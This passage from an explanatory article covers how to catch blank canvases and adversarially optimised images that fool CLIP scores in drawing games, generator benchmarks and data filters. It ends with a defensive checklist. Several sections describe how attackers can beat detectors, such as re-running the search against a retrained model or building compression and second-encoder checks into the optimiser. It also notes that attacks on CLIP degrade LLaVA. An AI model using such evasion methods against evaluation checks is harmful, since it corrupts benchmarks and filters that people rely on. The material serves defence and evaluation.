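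The length of an image's whitened vector could serve as a test for unusual images, since a longer vector means a less typical image. But Betser and colleagues found that artworks, graffiti and video game images had longer vectors than ordinary ImageNet photographs, and that pictures from an image generator tended to be less typical than the photographs they were based on. A cut-off based on photographs could therefore reject many of the images that a drawing game or a generator benchmark is supposed to score. It might also let a white canvas through, because nobody knows how long its vector would be.

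### Screening the input

A program can catch plain blanks without CLIP by measuring how much the pixel values vary. It should do this separately for red, green and blue, because a plain yellow canvas has very different values in the three channels.

With pixel values from 0 to 255, a canvas of one colour has a standard deviation of zero. The standard deviation is about 8 for a white canvas with 440 random specks and about 25 for a black line drawing that covers 1 percent of a white canvas. A threshold between 8 and 25 would reject the speckled canvas and keep the drawing, though it would also reject some very faint drawings. Dense random noise passes, with a standard deviation of about 74. A canvas that is half black and half white also passes, with the highest possible value, 127.5.

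The check is good at finding failed renderings and blacked-out pictures, but not at finding meaningless images in general. It should flag pictures for separate treatment instead of deleting them, since a blank image is correct for a prompt such as "plain white background".

Freiberger and colleagues trained a network to recognise fooling images. Their dataset had 80,000 images, half of them ordinary ImageNet photographs and half altered versions that each targeted 25 categories. They used 60,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The detector classified 99.01 percent of the test images correctly.

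That figure applies to only one kind of fooling image. All the altered pictures were made with projected gradient descent, which leaves visible patterns on a photograph, and all targeted the same CLIP model. The test didn't include the noise-like images, the images from the black-box search, or blank canvases, and there is no obvious reason why a detector that looks for patterns on photographs would flag a blank white image.

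The test was also far from normal conditions because half of its images were fooling images. If the detector's errors were split evenly between the two halves, it would wrongly flag about 1 percent of ordinary photographs. In a library of a million photographs, it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, even if only a handful of fooling images were present.

Freiberger and colleagues also tried to train CLIP to reject meaningless images. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and added a noise image and a fooling image to every batch, both labelled with a special "off-manifold" token. During training, a black-box search kept adapting the fooling image to the changing model.

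After this training, noise and the original fooling image scored well below typical photographs against the ImageNet labels. But when Freiberger and colleagues ran a new search on the retrained model, the image it found scored about as high as the photographs. This kind of training may be enough against noise that nobody has optimised, and it might work for blank canvases if the batches included them, but it doesn't stop someone who can search again.

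Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, edited one layer of CLIP's image encoder so that altered photographs would produce a strong signal, then adjusted the pictures that did. On ImageNet, the defended model correctly classified 39.6 percent of the attacked photographs. That share fell to 27.2 percent when the attacker also tried to keep the signal low to avoid detection.

The result also depended on how much weight the attack gave to avoiding detection. With ten times as much weight, the defended model's accuracy rose back to 34.7 percent, because causing errors then counted for relatively less in the attack. Testing a detector against only one version of an informed attack can therefore make it look stronger than it is. These tests used photographs with tiny changes, so they don't show whether the signal would respond to edited canvases.

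### Compressing the image or adding a second encoder

Most of the edited canvases from Gupta and colleagues' search no longer rank their target first after compression or cropping. The effect is stronger with Flickr30k captions than with ImageNet prompts. After JPEG compression, 3.1 percent of the 64 canvases still ranked their target first, and none did after cropping to the central 90 percent.

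A system could score every image before and after compressing or cropping it and flag any large drop. The edited canvases' scores fell by 0.11 to 0.16 on average after compression or the 90 percent crop. Gupta and colleagues don't report how much the scores of ordinary photographs fall, so each system would have to set its threshold using its own images. A plain white canvas passes this check because it stays white after compression and cropping.

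Another option is to require two encoders to agree, for example by accepting an image only if both rank the prompt among the top five of 1,000. For canvases made for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the prompt ranked in the top five 3.9 percent of the time with ViT-B/32 and 2.1 percent with DINOv3. Gupta and colleagues suggest studying this defence in future work. Their figures measure how well images made for one encoder work on another, not how well the defence would withstand someone trying to beat it.

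A second CLIP model does little to catch plain blanks if the system uses raw scores, because both OpenCLIP models give the white canvas a clearly positive average score. DINOv3 doesn't give it one, but it needs reference photographs of each subject, which are easy to find for spaniels but much harder for unusual subjects such as a raccoon driving a tractor.

Someone who knows about these checks could build them into the optimiser's search, by compressing every candidate before scoring it or by keeping an edit only when the lower of the two encoders' scores rises. Some evidence suggests that such searches can work. Gupta and colleagues' method could optimise for a text target and an image target at once in one encoder, and it ranked the intended target first in 74.0 percent of cases on ImageNet and 86.2 percent on Flickr30k. Zhang and colleagues' hubs also sometimes survived image processing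 that the attack had been designed for. These checks are therefore most useful against images made for one exact model and one exact set of pixels.

### Asking questions about the image

A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures, so unlike CLIP, it can answer "no" when asked whether an image matches a text. VQAScore uses such a model's probability of answering "yes" to that question as the score. TIFA, the test that exposed missing details in the safety-altered image generators, breaks the prompt into several questions and counts the correct answers.

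A blank image should do badly on both, but it may still score above zero. A model might answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana on a white canvas, because bananas usually are. Random guessing among four answers gets 25 percent right. The probability of "yes" also depends on the model's general tendency to agree. Anyone switching a benchmark to one of these metrics should therefore first use it to score white, black and noise images, as they should with CLIP.

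The new judge may also depend on CLIP. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, uses one of OpenAI's CLIP models as its image encoder. Wang and colleagues applied two published attacks to 100 MS-COCO photographs and asked LLaVA to describe them. On a scale where descriptions of the unaltered photographs scored 100, its descriptions scored 21.1 under one attack and 19.1 under the other. The defence raised these scores only to 24.6 and 23.6.

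Those attacks altered photographs, and edited canvases might not affect LLaVA the same way. Still, adding a language model to CLIP's encoder evidently doesn't make it safe from optimised images, so a judge with a different image encoder gives a more independent check. Gupta and colleagues also suggest having a captioning model describe the image and comparing the description with the prompt, but they haven't tested this. A description such as "coloured dots on a white background" would expose an edited canvas. Either approach takes more computing than a CLIP score, so a large system might use it only for top-ranked images or those close to a threshold.

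### A short checklist

For a drawing game:

- Reject untouched canvases, and flag single-colour ones unless the prompt calls for them.
- Rank drawings by their score minus their average over a few hundred of the game's other prompts.
- Enter white, black and coloured canvases as hidden competitors for each prompt, to see which drawings they beat.
- Keep a separate penalty for handwriting, because written words raise the part of the score that the subtraction leaves in place.

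For a benchmark of image generators:

- Publish the number of failed outputs, and give the average both with failures scored as zero and with failures left out.
- Report white, black, noise and mismatched scores for the same prompts and the exact CLIP version.
- Add a question-based metric, preferably with a different image encoder, and measure its blank-image baseline too.

For a data filter:

- Remove blank placeholders before scoring, unless their captions describe a blank image.
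- Set the threshold on the score minus the image's average over a prompt bank, using captions similar to those in the data.
- Resize and compress images before scoring them, and store the processed version that the filter approved.
- Send a sample of accepted images, including some of the highest-scoring ones, to a second encoder and a human reviewer.
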